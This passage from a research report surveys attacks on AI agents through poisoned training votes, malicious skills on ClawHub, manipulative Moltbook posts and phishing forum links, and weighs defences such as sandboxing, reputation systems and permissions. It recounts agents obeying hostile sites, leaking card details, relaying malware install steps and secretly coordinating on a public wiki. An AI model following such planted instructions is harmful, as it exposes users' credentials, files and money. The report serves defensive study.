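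The coding result is therefore more worrying for learned procedures. Like SkillPoison, it makes a familiar habit more common instead of introducing a strange new one. Programmers sometimes have legitimate reasons to switch off the security check, such as testing software on their own computers, and the harm comes from doing it everywhere.

The attack was far weaker with DPO than with KTO, the training method used in the main experiments. KTO trains on separate upvotes and downvotes, while DPO trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. With DPO, the false statement appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The paper calls these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below the 51% and 65% measured with KTO.

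The researchers built the training data themselves and did not send votes to any commercial service. They used GPT-5 only to check whether a stronger model would follow the request to choose at random. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. A company may discard votes on such odd prompts, limit the number of votes it uses from each account, or check a new model for unexpected changes before releasing it.

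## What happens when agents act on what they read?

An agent can read bad content without anything going wrong. Exposure means the agent reads the content, adoption means the agent follows it, and harm means someone loses something as a result.

| Stage | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An agent's search returns a renaming procedure without a backup step | Records of what agents saw |
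| Adoption | The agent recommends, stores or follows the procedure | Records of what agents did |
| Harm | The owner loses photographs | Reports from owners, or traces of the damage |

Most published figures measure exposure. Downloads and installs fall between exposure and adoption, because a person or program fetched the content but may never have used it.

### Exposure on Moltbook

In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the firm 10a Labs classed 18.28% of Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. It collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 agents had published between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model first separated out the benign posts, then sorted the rest into the three categories. If a post fitted several categories, the model chose the most severe.

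| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic: harassment, insults or hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative: covert pressure, such as appeals to fear or demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious: scams, theft of credentials or harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Not benign, but without a category | 513 | 0.22% |

Manipulative posts make up 70% of the total, but this category is the least reliable. Experts checked about 400 posts across all categories and disagreed with the model most often about manipulation. 10a Labs warns that the category may include too many posts. For example, it covers anti-human rhetoric, which doesn't teach a procedure.

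The 1.48% figure is a better guide to the danger for agents that learn from the forum. A security specialist also reviewed the posts in this category, which include instructions to run commands, install untrusted skills or upvote particular posts. Even this category is mixed, since 5.36% of it consists of predictions of civilisational collapse from two accounts.

A post can appear on the site without many agents reading it. On 31 January, two accounts published 7,179 spam posts, equal to about 17% of the posts that 10a Labs classed as harmful. Nearly 5,000 appeared within one minute. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that a typical heartbeat requested only the 15 newest posts every 30 minutes, so most of that burst probably went unread. 10a Labs did not measure how often agents saw harmful posts, and it says it did not try to measure whether the posts changed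 any agent's behaviour.

The essay *No Agent's Land* reprints 10a Labs' study with a commentary. The commentary argues that outsiders compete for the obedience of Moltbook's agent population, and that owners can no longer assume they control their agents. This is an interpretation of the study's results and adds no measurements.

### How many skills are bad?

Estimates of the share of bad skills differ by a factor of nearly 300. Saha and colleagues cite reports that up to 47% of ClawHub skills show malicious behaviour or security issues. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%.

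The main reason is that some studies count malicious skills and others count skills with risky features. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) defines a malicious skill as one whose code or instructions were designed to cause harmful or unauthorised actions. A risky feature is one that could cause damage if the skill were malicious, faulty or hijacked. A legitimate skill for renaming files has to read and change them and may run a script, so it has risky features even if it works perfectly.

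Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured malicious intent and exposure to damage in 6,309 skills from the ClawHub and SkillsMP registries. Their system classified 5.4% of the skills as malicious or suspicious. It found serious exposure to damage, or a specific risk, in 49.0%, and at least one powerful capability, such as running commands or reading files, in 70.2%. Four in five of the skills with high or critical exposure showed no sign of malicious intent.

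The same gap appears in ClawHub's own verdicts. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) covers the latest versions of 67,453 skills. The registry had labelled 206 of them malicious and 25,504 suspicious. VirusTotal, which looks for known malware, flagged 73% of the malicious skills. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky behaviour by agents, flagged 75% of the suspicious skills but only 7% of the malicious ones.

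The table also includes two counts by the security company Koi, which examined ClawHub in February 2026.

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% |
| Koc | 67,453 | "Malicious" verdict from ClawHub | 0.31% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Malicious or suspicious verdict | 5.4% |
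| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | Malicious skills | about 7.7% |
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Koc | 67,453 | "Suspicious" verdict from ClawHub | 37.8% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Risk | 49.0% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | At least one powerful capability | 70.2% |

Timing explains part of the remaining difference. Koi's first count came soon after one campaign had added 335 malicious skills to a small registry. Two weeks later, Koi's count had more than doubled, but the percentage was lower because the registry had nearly quadrupled. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a March estimate from Cisco that the campaign had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had passed 10,700 in mid-February. Cisco probably divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier registry size.

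Reported counts of unsafe skills also depend on the standard of proof. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 skills in seven registries. Human reviewers confirmed 400 of them, so more than a third of the flags were false alarms. *Context Matters* (2026) ran five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least two scanners flagged 8.7% of the skills, but all five flagged only 33, or 0.12%.

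Strict counts can also miss malicious skills. The team that confirmed 157 ran only the 4,287 skills that a quick scan had marked as suspicious. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, so 76 is not a full count. They also counted copies under different names separately, so the number of different attacks is lower than 76.

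Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen "benign" skills in full and found no missed threats. They do not report how many of the flagged skills were malicious. About a third of the skills with any threat signal were tools for attacking computer systems, which security testers may use legitimately.

In their data, popular skills were not consistently safer. On ClawHub, the share with a threat signal was 4.6% among the least downloaded skills in the sample and 2.0% among the most downloaded, but the share with risks rose from 62.4% to 69.6%, presumably because popular skills do more. On SkillsMP, threats showed no trend with the number of stars. The sample left out both the most popular skills and those that nobody used.

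These estimates give little information about false procedures. A renaming skill that omits the backup step contains no malware and would probably pass as benign, even if its author left it out on purpose.

### Adoption of links and recommendations

In early 2025, Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University tested whether forum posts could lead agents to hostile websites. They wrote Reddit posts on subjects such as where to buy a certain shoe that linked to a site they controlled. According to *Phishing for Agents*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, agents that searched for the shoe found the posts, followed the link and obeyed the site's instructions. Every agent tested gave away credit card details in all ten trials and sent a fraudulent email from the user's account in all ten trials.

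These tests are now mainly of historical interest. The success rates apply only to agents that had already reached the hostile site, so they do not measure how often a post would lead an agent there.

Zenity Labs ran a larger test on Moltbook a year later. Zenity first tried posts on its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. These agents largely ignored simple injected commands and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam, but often responded to posts that resembled ordinary discussions about agents. Zenity then published such posts from several accounts, with a link to a harmless page that recorded each visit. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries.

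This is good evidence that posts can prompt many agents to open a link, but weaker evidence that agents would obey a harmful instruction, since opening links is a normal part of browsing. Zenity does not know how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. Internet addresses also give only a rough count of agents, because one agent can change its address and several can share one.

Island's tests involved real malware. Assistants recommended malicious GitHub repositories that posed as agent tools. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) attributes the repositories to a campaign called FakeGit, which used about 6,600 accounts. Island uses the term "AgentBaiting" for cases where an agent looking for a tool finds such a repository and passes its instructions on to the user.

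Claude Code gave different answers across runs when asked for a free skill for writing film-style prompts. In one run, it passed on a malicious skill's installation steps, including advice to click past a Windows security warning. In others, it recognised that the skill's contents were suspicious and refused to recommend it.

When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free server that connects agents to Walmart, both recommended the same malicious repository. Island lists it with only five stars, so a high star count cannot explain the recommendations. The request was narrow, so a repository with the right words in its name may have had few competitors.

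The agents in these tests did not install anything, and a user would still have had to follow the instructions. Island did not report a success rate, but Chen and colleagues' test of skill recommendations suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model. In the tests by O'Reilly and AIR, agents themselves carried out the test skills' instructions on users' own computers.

Island also measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 FakeGit repositories, but many of these repositories had nothing to do with skills. Scripts and security scanners may account for some of the downloads, and the downloaded program does nothing until someone runs it. The campaign also had more than 600 listings in public registries, which are a better sign of how far its fake skills and servers had spread. Some registries had copied the attackers' installation instructions onto their own pages.

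### ClawHavoc and the question of victims

The 335 skills in Koi's first count belonged to a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. They were disguised as useful tools, including 111 for cryptocurrency and 57 for YouTube. Of the 335, 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. Each skill listed a supposedly required program that was actually malware. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

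Koi does not report how many people lost anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* describes a separate count by the researcher Paul McCarty, who found 386 malicious skills. The most popular publisher's skills had almost 7,000 downloads. The skills McCarty found used the same server as ClawHavoc, so the two counts probably overlap.

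The 7,000 downloads can't be counted as 7,000 victims, because a victim also had to carry out the extra installation step or let an agent do it, and O'Reilly's test in January had shown that anyone could inflate ClawHub's download counts. But the lack of known victims is not strong evidence that there were none, because someone whose password is stolen may never find out how it happened.

ClawHub then added automatic scanning, but some malicious skills still got through. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that remained available between February and May 2026:

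- Two posed as assistants for traders and used ClawHavoc's method with a new server and a different password stealer.
- One hid its malicious instruction in a file padded to about 22 megabytes, which is too large for many scanners.
- One gave financial advice but told the agent to use links that earned its publisher a commission.
- One had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's own wallet, and the operator planned to buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any.

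The financial advice skill shows that a procedure can benefit its author without stealing anything. The skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website each time an agent used it, and the publisher could change that list whenever a different product paid better. The result would look like expert advice, and a user might never notice the difference.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many victims there were or how much they lost. Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's software, so the two companies' reports are not commercially independent.

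The clearest evidence of actual harm comes from a campaign called TrojanPony, which had been publishing fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR found 487 public repositories with the campaign's malware on 26 November. Most were copies, but 20 belonged to real developers. The attacker had altered those 20 using a stolen GitHub access token, so at least one developer had lost control of an account. However, the 20 repositories may belong to fewer than 20 people, and the attacker could have stolen the token by some means other than the fake skills.

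Headlines sometimes present install counts as evidence of harm. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* cites the 1.7 million installs of the fake Paperclip skills, but that total does not show how many people lost anything.

### Benefits of sharing a forum

Reading other agents' posts can also make agents much better at a task. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave agents 12 difficult tasks, such as speeding up programs and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each agent ran on the model Qwen3.8-27B and had 12 hours and its own workspace. Some worked alone, and others in teams of ten that shared a forum, where any member could post or read at any time. Nobody assigned roles. A program scored every attempt.

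A team's score was the best result from any member, so the fair comparison is with the best of ten agents working alone, who also have ten chances to do well. On a task of classifying points in a network, one agent averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten lone agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. Of the 27-point gap between one agent and a team, about 17 points came from having ten attempts and about 10 from working together. Teams beat the best of ten lone agents on eight of the 12 tasks.

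The researchers then compared ten separate teams of ten with 100 lone agents, taking the best result from each group. The teams won on ten of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The table shows five of the tasks, including the two that the teams lost.

| Task | Average of one agent | Average of one team of ten | Best of ten teams compared with best of 100 lone agents |
|---|---|---|---|
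| Formal mathematical proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | +187.7% |
| Tracing groundwater pollution | 49.1 | 76.5 | +22.1% |
| Classifying points in a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17.0% |
| Choosing which data to label | 0.451 | 0.530 | −1.6% |
| Speeding up a language model's output | 0.724 | 1.334 | −7.9% |

A simple model explains how ten teams can beat 100 separate attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N attempts is

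μ + σ × a(N)

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), and a(N) grows slowly with the number of attempts. It is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On the network task, σ was 8.5 for teams and 11.8 for lone agents. The formula predicts 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 for ten teams and 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 for 100 lone agents. The teams' higher average outweighs their smaller number of attempts.

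Putting all 100 agents on one forum worked less well than splitting them into ten teams of ten, which scored 8% to 30% higher on the four tasks where the researchers tried this. A single team gets only one attempt, and a(1) is zero. The team of 100 also had a lower average than a team of 64 on all four tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying, which spreads a good solution through a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach. However, they ran only one to five teams of each large size. The largest teams' forum index also showed only new and unread posts, which may also have lowered their scores.

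Most forum posts reported what an agent had tried and the score it got, including failures. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, teams did worse than lone agents on all three tasks compared. Organising agents into a team was therefore not enough to produce the benefit.

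These conditions were much safer than those on a public forum. All the agents had the same goal, nobody was trying to deceive them, and they could check any suggestion with the scoring program. A false post could waste a teammate's time but could not make a bad solution score well.

### When agents' posts become evidence

On a public forum, agents' reports and votes become evidence for the agents that read them later. For example, an agent follows the renaming procedure without making a backup, finds all the photographs in place, upvotes the post and comments that the procedure worked. The next agent sees a higher score and a favourable report, so it is more likely to choose the same procedure and add its own report.

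Reports of success can mislead agents even if every report is honest. Suppose a procedure loses photographs in one folder out of 100, and each agent uses it on one folder. The chance that the first 20 agents all report success is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Their reports would make the procedure look reliable, although 20 successes are too few to reveal such a rare fault. If later agents choose the procedure because of its high score, a safer procedure will get fewer trials and fewer favourable reports.

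A manipulator can start this process with a few false reports or votes. Zenity's accounts upvoted one another's posts on Moltbook, supplying 14 of the 35 upvotes on one post. Other agents then published variations of Zenity's posts. A later reader could mistake these for independent sources, and Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was more easily persuaded when several different sources agreed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one operator can use many agents to create an apparent consensus faster than anyone can check who is behind it.

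Repeated visits also distort upvote and comment counts. Zenity found that agents often fetched the same top posts at each heartbeat. An agent could comment on a post each time, but a second upvote cancelled its first. This may partly explain De Marzo and colleagues' finding that upvotes grew more slowly than comments.

Agents may use public pages this way even on sites not designed for them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI agents exchanged answers and advice on a public wiki in 2026.

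There is evidence for each part of the loop, but none of these studies followed a bad procedure from one agent's post to another agent's action and then to its vote. The team experiment comes closest, since agents read one another's reports, copied solutions and posted the results, but its scoring program kept bad solutions from looking good. A renaming procedure on Moltbook has no such check, and an agent that loses photographs by following it may not notice or report the loss.

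## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Before any agent reads a bad procedure, a platform can make its counts harder to fake or give them less influence. Pooled ratings and checks at installation come next, followed by limits on what an agent stores and does.

### Counts that are harder to fake

ClawHub's install count is harder to fake than its download count because it counts each logged-in user only once. However, OpenClaw records nothing for users who aren't logged in or who have switched reporting off, so an honest author's skill with many such users looks less popular than it is.

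In return, every install belongs to an account, which also helps detect coordinated accounts. When a user deletes an account, its installs disappear from the counts. If a ban has the same effect, ClawHub could remove a manipulator's fake installs without estimating how many there were. This offers little protection if manipulators can get new accounts cheaply.

The checks also have to cover every way of changing the counter. Silverfort bypassed ClawHub's checks because the developers had left one function unprotected, and the developers fixed it only after an outsider had read the code.

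### Hidden and delayed counts

A platform can also hide a new post's score for a while, so that later voters can't copy earlier ones. Taylor (2013), who worked on the upvote experiment with Muchnik and Aral, reports that an artificial early upvote raised comments' final scores by 25%. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because some people voted to correct them.

Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for a limited period since 2013. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani (2020) compared 68 matched communities on software development and data science. Those with hidden scores had more contributions of both high and low quality, but fewer that took real effort, such as comments containing code. They found little or no evidence that hiding scores drew attention away from early comments, the effect that would matter most against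 a manipulator. Moderators chose the setting, so the communities may have differed in other ways. Reddit also kept using the hidden scores to sort comments.

The order of posts may matter more to agents than visible popularity counts do. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes a simulated feed, modelled on Moltbook, in which likes were hidden, built up naturally or started at levels the researchers chose. The agents' attention depended on a post's position, not its visible popularity. Hashemi and colleagues, however, found that visible counts influenced all 13 of their models even when the titles were in random order. They did not test hidden counts with the most popular titles on top, which is the combination Reddit's setting produces. The safest reading is that a platform would have to change both the display of counts and the order of posts.

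Another approach keeps the votes and corrects them afterwards. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) presents a method that estimates how much a high rank and earlier upvotes raise the chance of another upvote. It then calculates what that chance would have been at a different rank, or if earlier votes had been evenly split. This addresses honest voters' tendency to follow the crowd, but the method would treat a fake vote like any other.

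### Random ordering

Shuffling search results takes away a manipulator's guaranteed place at the top, but it doesn't stop agents from choosing by position. In *Advertising to Agents*, when two tools had identical listings, the first one's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude favoured the second. With a random order, two equally good tools would each get a fair share overall, but an agent would pick a worse tool more often whenever that tool landed in the favoured place.

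Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed a compromise for web search engines, which had the same problem with new pages. The engine keeps the first k − 1 results in order. For each later place, it picks a random new page with probability r, and otherwise the next most popular page. If a skill registry did this with k = 2 and r = 0.1, the top skill would keep its place, and the other nine places on a page of ten would contain 0.9 new skills on average. If there were 500 untried skills for renaming files, each would appear on the first page about once in 560 searches.

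They tested a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations, where 962 volunteers, split at random into two groups, rated how funny the items were over 45 days. One group saw new items just below 20th place, while the other saw a strict popularity ranking. The share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the first group. However, there was only one group of each kind, and Music Lab later showed how much popularity rankings can differ by chance.

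The drawback is that users see more untested skills, most of which may be poor. A manipulator could also publish dozens of new skills to get more of the random places, so a registry would need to check new skills before promoting them.

### Cairn and the pooling of experience

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, which collects reports of how well something worked for agents, whereas download counts record how often agents fetched it. An agent looks up a tool, website or other agent before using it, and afterwards submits a rating between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless), with reasons if it has any. A small language model can produce these ratings automatically at little cost.

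For each item, Cairn keeps a total α for good evidence and a total β for bad evidence, both starting at 1. A rating s adds s to α and 1 − s to β, or half as much if the agent only inspected the item. The score is then

score = c × α / (α + β) + (1 − c) × 0.5, with c = n / (n + 3)

where n is the amount of evidence so far (α + β − 2) and c is the confidence. An item without ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero. One perfect rating raises the score only to 0.54, while ten raise it to 0.82. Evidence also loses half its weight every three days, so without new ratings that 0.82 would fall to 0.72 in three days. A manipulator has to keep supplying fake ratings.

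The rapid fading penalises good tools that few agents use. By default, Cairn recommends an item only if its confidence is at least 0.3. If one agent a week uses and rates an item, its confidence peaks at about 0.29 after each rating, so Cairn would never recommend it, however good the ratings.

Chard and colleagues simulated communities with honest, faulty and malicious agents. For faulty agents, the scores matched the true rate of correct answers to within 0.017 on average. Cairn identified persistent liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random. When agents refused to deal with anyone scoring below a cut-off, detection fell from 1.00 to 0.07 on a measure where 1 is perfect, because nobody was using the suspected agents any more and no new evidence about them arrived.

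Cairn also fails once honest raters lose their majority. When close to half the raters gave every other agent a zero, the system wrongly condemned nearly all the honest agents. Raters need an access key, but the formula weights every key's ratings equally. Cairn therefore works only if no operator can obtain enough keys to outvote everyone else. That is a strong assumption for a community like early Moltbook, where the average owner had 88 agents. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

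Warnings were also hard to find. On Cairn's live data, covering 218 tools and data sources, a search by task put the right item in the top five results 65% of the time, but 34% of the time for items with mostly bad ratings.

In a separate trial, a language model rated three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook. The ratings had almost no correlation with upvotes (0.03) or karma (0.02). This adds to the evidence that Moltbook's scores do not reflect quality, at least as a language model judges it. The model read the comments but did not try any of the procedures in them, so the trial did not test whether Cairn can tell working advice from faulty advice.

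### AgentValve and the limit on Sybil accounts

AgentValve (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), designed for payments between agents on a blockchain, limits how much a group of Sybil accounts can gain, regardless of the group's size. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others. A payment goes through only if chains of trust with enough free capacity connect the buyer to the seller, and it reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the result. A good report releases the capacity and adds new trust in the seller, while a bad report destroys the capacity.

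Suppose honest agents trust two of an attacker's accounts with $10 each. The attacker then creates 10,000 more accounts that trust one another with millions of dollars. Every payment from an honest agent to any of these accounts still has to pass through one of the two original links, so at most $20 is at risk at any moment. In general, the loss cannot exceed the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones.

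In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts, the amount at risk stayed at this limit, but it grew in proportion to the number of accounts under a rule that only counted positive reviews. The limit follows from the mathematics, so the tests mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly.

Approving an ordinary payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times as much as a plain transfer, and more when the chain of trust is longer. Refused payments are a bigger drawback. In a network of 1,055 agents built from real Ethereum transactions, AgentValve approved only half of the test requests even under the most permissive settings. For 44% of requests, the agents had too little trust between them for any settings to help. AgentValve approved every request in a much denser simulated network, so refusals mainly affect young markets and newcomers.

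AgentValve works without identifying who owns an account. It relies on a starting group of agents, called TrustRoots, that everyone assumes to be honest. New sellers can buy trust from them for a non-refundable fee equal in value to the trust they receive, so an attacker gets no free trust by opening extra accounts.

Buyers must also notice bad service and report it in time. If a seller's renaming service leaves out the backup, the buyer may be satisfied for months, and their good report will increase trust in the seller. If the buyer stays silent, the system treats the result as neutral and frees the capacity. The limit therefore applies only to losses at any one moment, and repeated losses can add up to more than the limit.

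AgentValve covers payments, so it would not stop fake upvotes or downloads. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, SumUp, that used similar trust links to limit the influence of votes. A registry could do the same, though votes from honest newcomers would count for little.

### Reviewing skills before publication

ClawHub now reviews each new version of a skill before publishing it. According to OpenClaw, three scanners look for known malware, dangerous code and risky instructions. A language model then uses their findings and the publisher's record to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

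The three scanners rarely flag the same skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and all three flagged 0.69% of the registry. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions, flagged 48.7% of all skills, so blocking everything it flags would remove nearly half of the registry. ClawHub shows these findings as advice instead of blocking the skills.

The error rate of the final verdict is unknown. According to Koc, GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the published data, which do not yet include human judgements for comparison. The model reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy.

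ClawHub can hide a publisher's listings after a severe finding until someone has reviewed the problem, according to ClawHub's *Safety and Operations*. This limits the damage, but a false alarm would hide an honest publisher's work from searches.

A review also protects users only if they install the files that the registry reviewed. OSV's *GHSA 3vvq q2qc 7rmp* (2026) records that, until a fix in version 2026.4.8, OpenClaw could install plugin packages from ClawHub without checking their integrity. Koc lists a digital signature as the last step of the review process, but ClawHub had only proposed it. Neither an integrity check nor a signature would catch a change to an outside page that the skill links to, which was the method used in AIR's test.

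### Running skills in a sandbox

If a scanner only reads a skill's files, an attacker can evade it by changing how the skill looks without changing what it does. A registry can use a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to observe what happens when an agent uses the skill.

*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) presents one such system, SkillDetonate. Its developers are at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. SkillDetonate gives the skill to an agent and records which files and network connections are used by the programs that run as a result. When the agent opens a sensitive file, such as one containing passwords, it receives a numbered marker in place of the contents. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if marked data goes to an unapproved internet address, the skill changes files outside the permitted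 folders, or the skill runs a program from an untrusted source.

SkillDetonate detected 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real malicious skills, with about 2% false alarms. Each figure needs some qualification:

- The 97% covers the original attacks and two kinds of disguise. Against a third kind, which other researchers had developed, the system detected 89%.
- The 87% covers 622 real skills whose harmful behaviour could run in a Linux sandbox. The researchers excluded another 81. If a registry's sandbox missed all of those, the detection rate would be about 77%.
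- The 2% corresponds to three false alarms in 150 tests of harmless synthetic skills. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%, and real skills may behave less predictably.

Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, used harmless skills from the real OpenClaw registry. Their system analyses each skill, then prepares a task and files meant to trigger any harmful behaviour. It detected 88% of 50 malicious skills and raised false alarms on 8% of 50 harmless ones. With only four false alarms, this rate is also uncertain, but it is a reason not to treat 2% as typical.

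Most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. In other cases, the attack needed an account or server that the sandbox did not provide. A skill might also detect that it is being tested and do nothing harmful during the test.

A sandbox of this kind also has trouble detecting a procedure that is merely bad. A skill for renaming photographs has to change files in the owner's folder, so the registry would have to permit those changes. SkillDetonate would then not flag a skill that renames the photographs without backing them up.

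The tests took an average of 153 seconds each, compared with 21 seconds for a scanner that only reads files. Testing 10,000 skills one after another would take almost 18 days, although a registry could run many tests in parallel.

### How often an alarm is right

As with tests for manipulated ratings, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common the problem is. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, then

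share of alarms that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a registry tests 10,000 skills, of which 5% are malicious. If it detects 87% of the malicious skills, it catches 435 of 500. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,500 harmless ones, that adds 190 false alarms, so about 70% of its 625 alarms are correct. If only 0.5% of the skills are malicious, the registry catches about 43 of 50 at the same rates but wrongly flags 199, so only about 18% of its alarms are correct. The last column shows the result with the rates that Lan and Xiao measured.

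| Malicious skills among 10,000 | Caught (87%) | False alarms (2%) | Alarms that are right | Alarms that are right at 88% and 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 435 | 190 | 70% | 37% |
| 50 (0.5%) | about 43 | 199 | 18% | 5% |
| 30 (0.3%) | 26 | 199 | 12% | 3% |

The share of malicious skills in the last row is close to the share that ClawHub classed as malicious in its own review. At that rate, automatic blocking would remove about eight legitimate skills for every malicious one. If the registry used the test only to choose skills for human review, then in the case shown in the second row, reviewers would read about 240 skills instead of 10,000 and find most of the malicious ones.

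An attacker can also try more than once. If the test has an 87% chance of catching each malicious skill, and its misses are independent, an attacker who submits ten different skills has about a 75% chance of getting at least one through.

### Tracing what an agent has learned

Some bad procedures will reach agents despite these checks. An agent could ignore all user-generated content, but it would lose the useful procedures too. Recording provenance would instead let the agent's owner undo the learning later. When the agent stores the renaming procedure, its software would also store the address of the post, the date and a copy of the text. If the post turned out to be false, the owner could remove the stored copy and everything the agent had learned from it.

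Recording where an agent's skills and memories come from is still mostly a proposal. Ying and colleagues recommended it but did not test it. OpenClaw has put part of the idea into practice. Every skill on ClawHub now comes with a Skill Card, a document in an open format from NVIDIA that lists the skill's publisher and origin. The card does not cover what an agent writes into its own memory.

SkillDetonate shows that software can use markers to trace some information through an agent's context. Without the markers, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, because the system could no longer distinguish skills that sent sensitive data somewhere from skills that only opened a file. But the markers work because the model passes them on unchanged. When a model learns a procedure, it rewrites the text and may combine several sources, so the software would have to record the sources as the model writes.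 If a skill came from 15 records and one was false, deleting the skill would also discard what the agent had learned from the other 14.

### Trial runs before adoption

An agent could test a new procedure on a copy of the owner's files and store it only if it passes. Two studies provide evidence for parts of this approach. Cheng and colleagues used software to check whether agents with skills completed their tasks, and in Wang and colleagues' team experiment, a scoring program kept bad solutions from looking good. Neither study tested whether trial runs keep poisoned procedures out of an agent's memory.

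The result would depend on what the trial checks. If a procedure loses photographs in one folder out of 100, an agent would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a loss, but a missing backup shows up in a single run if the test looks for the copies. Someone therefore has to think of the right check in advance, and each trial takes computing time.

Trials can also miss a habit that is harmful only in some situations. SkillPoison's records all came from tasks in which the habit had worked, so the habit would also have passed a trial on similar tasks.

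### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit what an agent can do with a bad procedure. For example, an owner could let the renaming skill rename files in one folder but not delete files, open other folders or use the internet. These limits would have stopped a skill that really steals passwords from reading or sending them, as long as the software enforced the limits on every program the skill started.

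This defence is inconvenient because owners would have to approve many exceptions, and they might start approving them without reading them. Pandey and colleagues found that most skills have at least one powerful capability. An email skill, for example, needs access to both messages and the internet, which is enough to leak the messages.

Silverfort recommends limiting agents to actions their owners explicitly permit, but offers no test of this. *Cloak and Detonate* cites several systems that enforce rules on how agents use tools. The closest evidence for learned skills comes from SkillJack's action monitor, which worked well on one pipeline and poorly on the other until the researchers added more patterns.

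Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent harm from actions the owner allows. An agent with permission to rename files can still give two photographs the same name and overwrite one, unless the software prevents it. An agent needs no special permission to recommend a product because of a false comment.

### The law on fake engagement

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, which took effect in October 2024, also bans buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or likes. It defines these indicators as metrics that the public uses to assess social media influence. The ban applies only if the buyer or seller knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and only if the indicators materially misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose.

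Download counts in a registry do not fit this definition well. A registry may not be social media, and downloads measure the use of a skill more than the influence of its author. The definition also refers to the public and does not mention software that reads counts on a person's behalf. But people see the same counts on ClawHub and GitHub, so they would not fall outside the rule just because agents also read them. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a count that only agents see.

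The rule raises a different difficulty on Moltbook, a forum for agents where every vote comes from a program. It treats indicators generated by bots as fake, so a literal reading would count honest votes as fake too.

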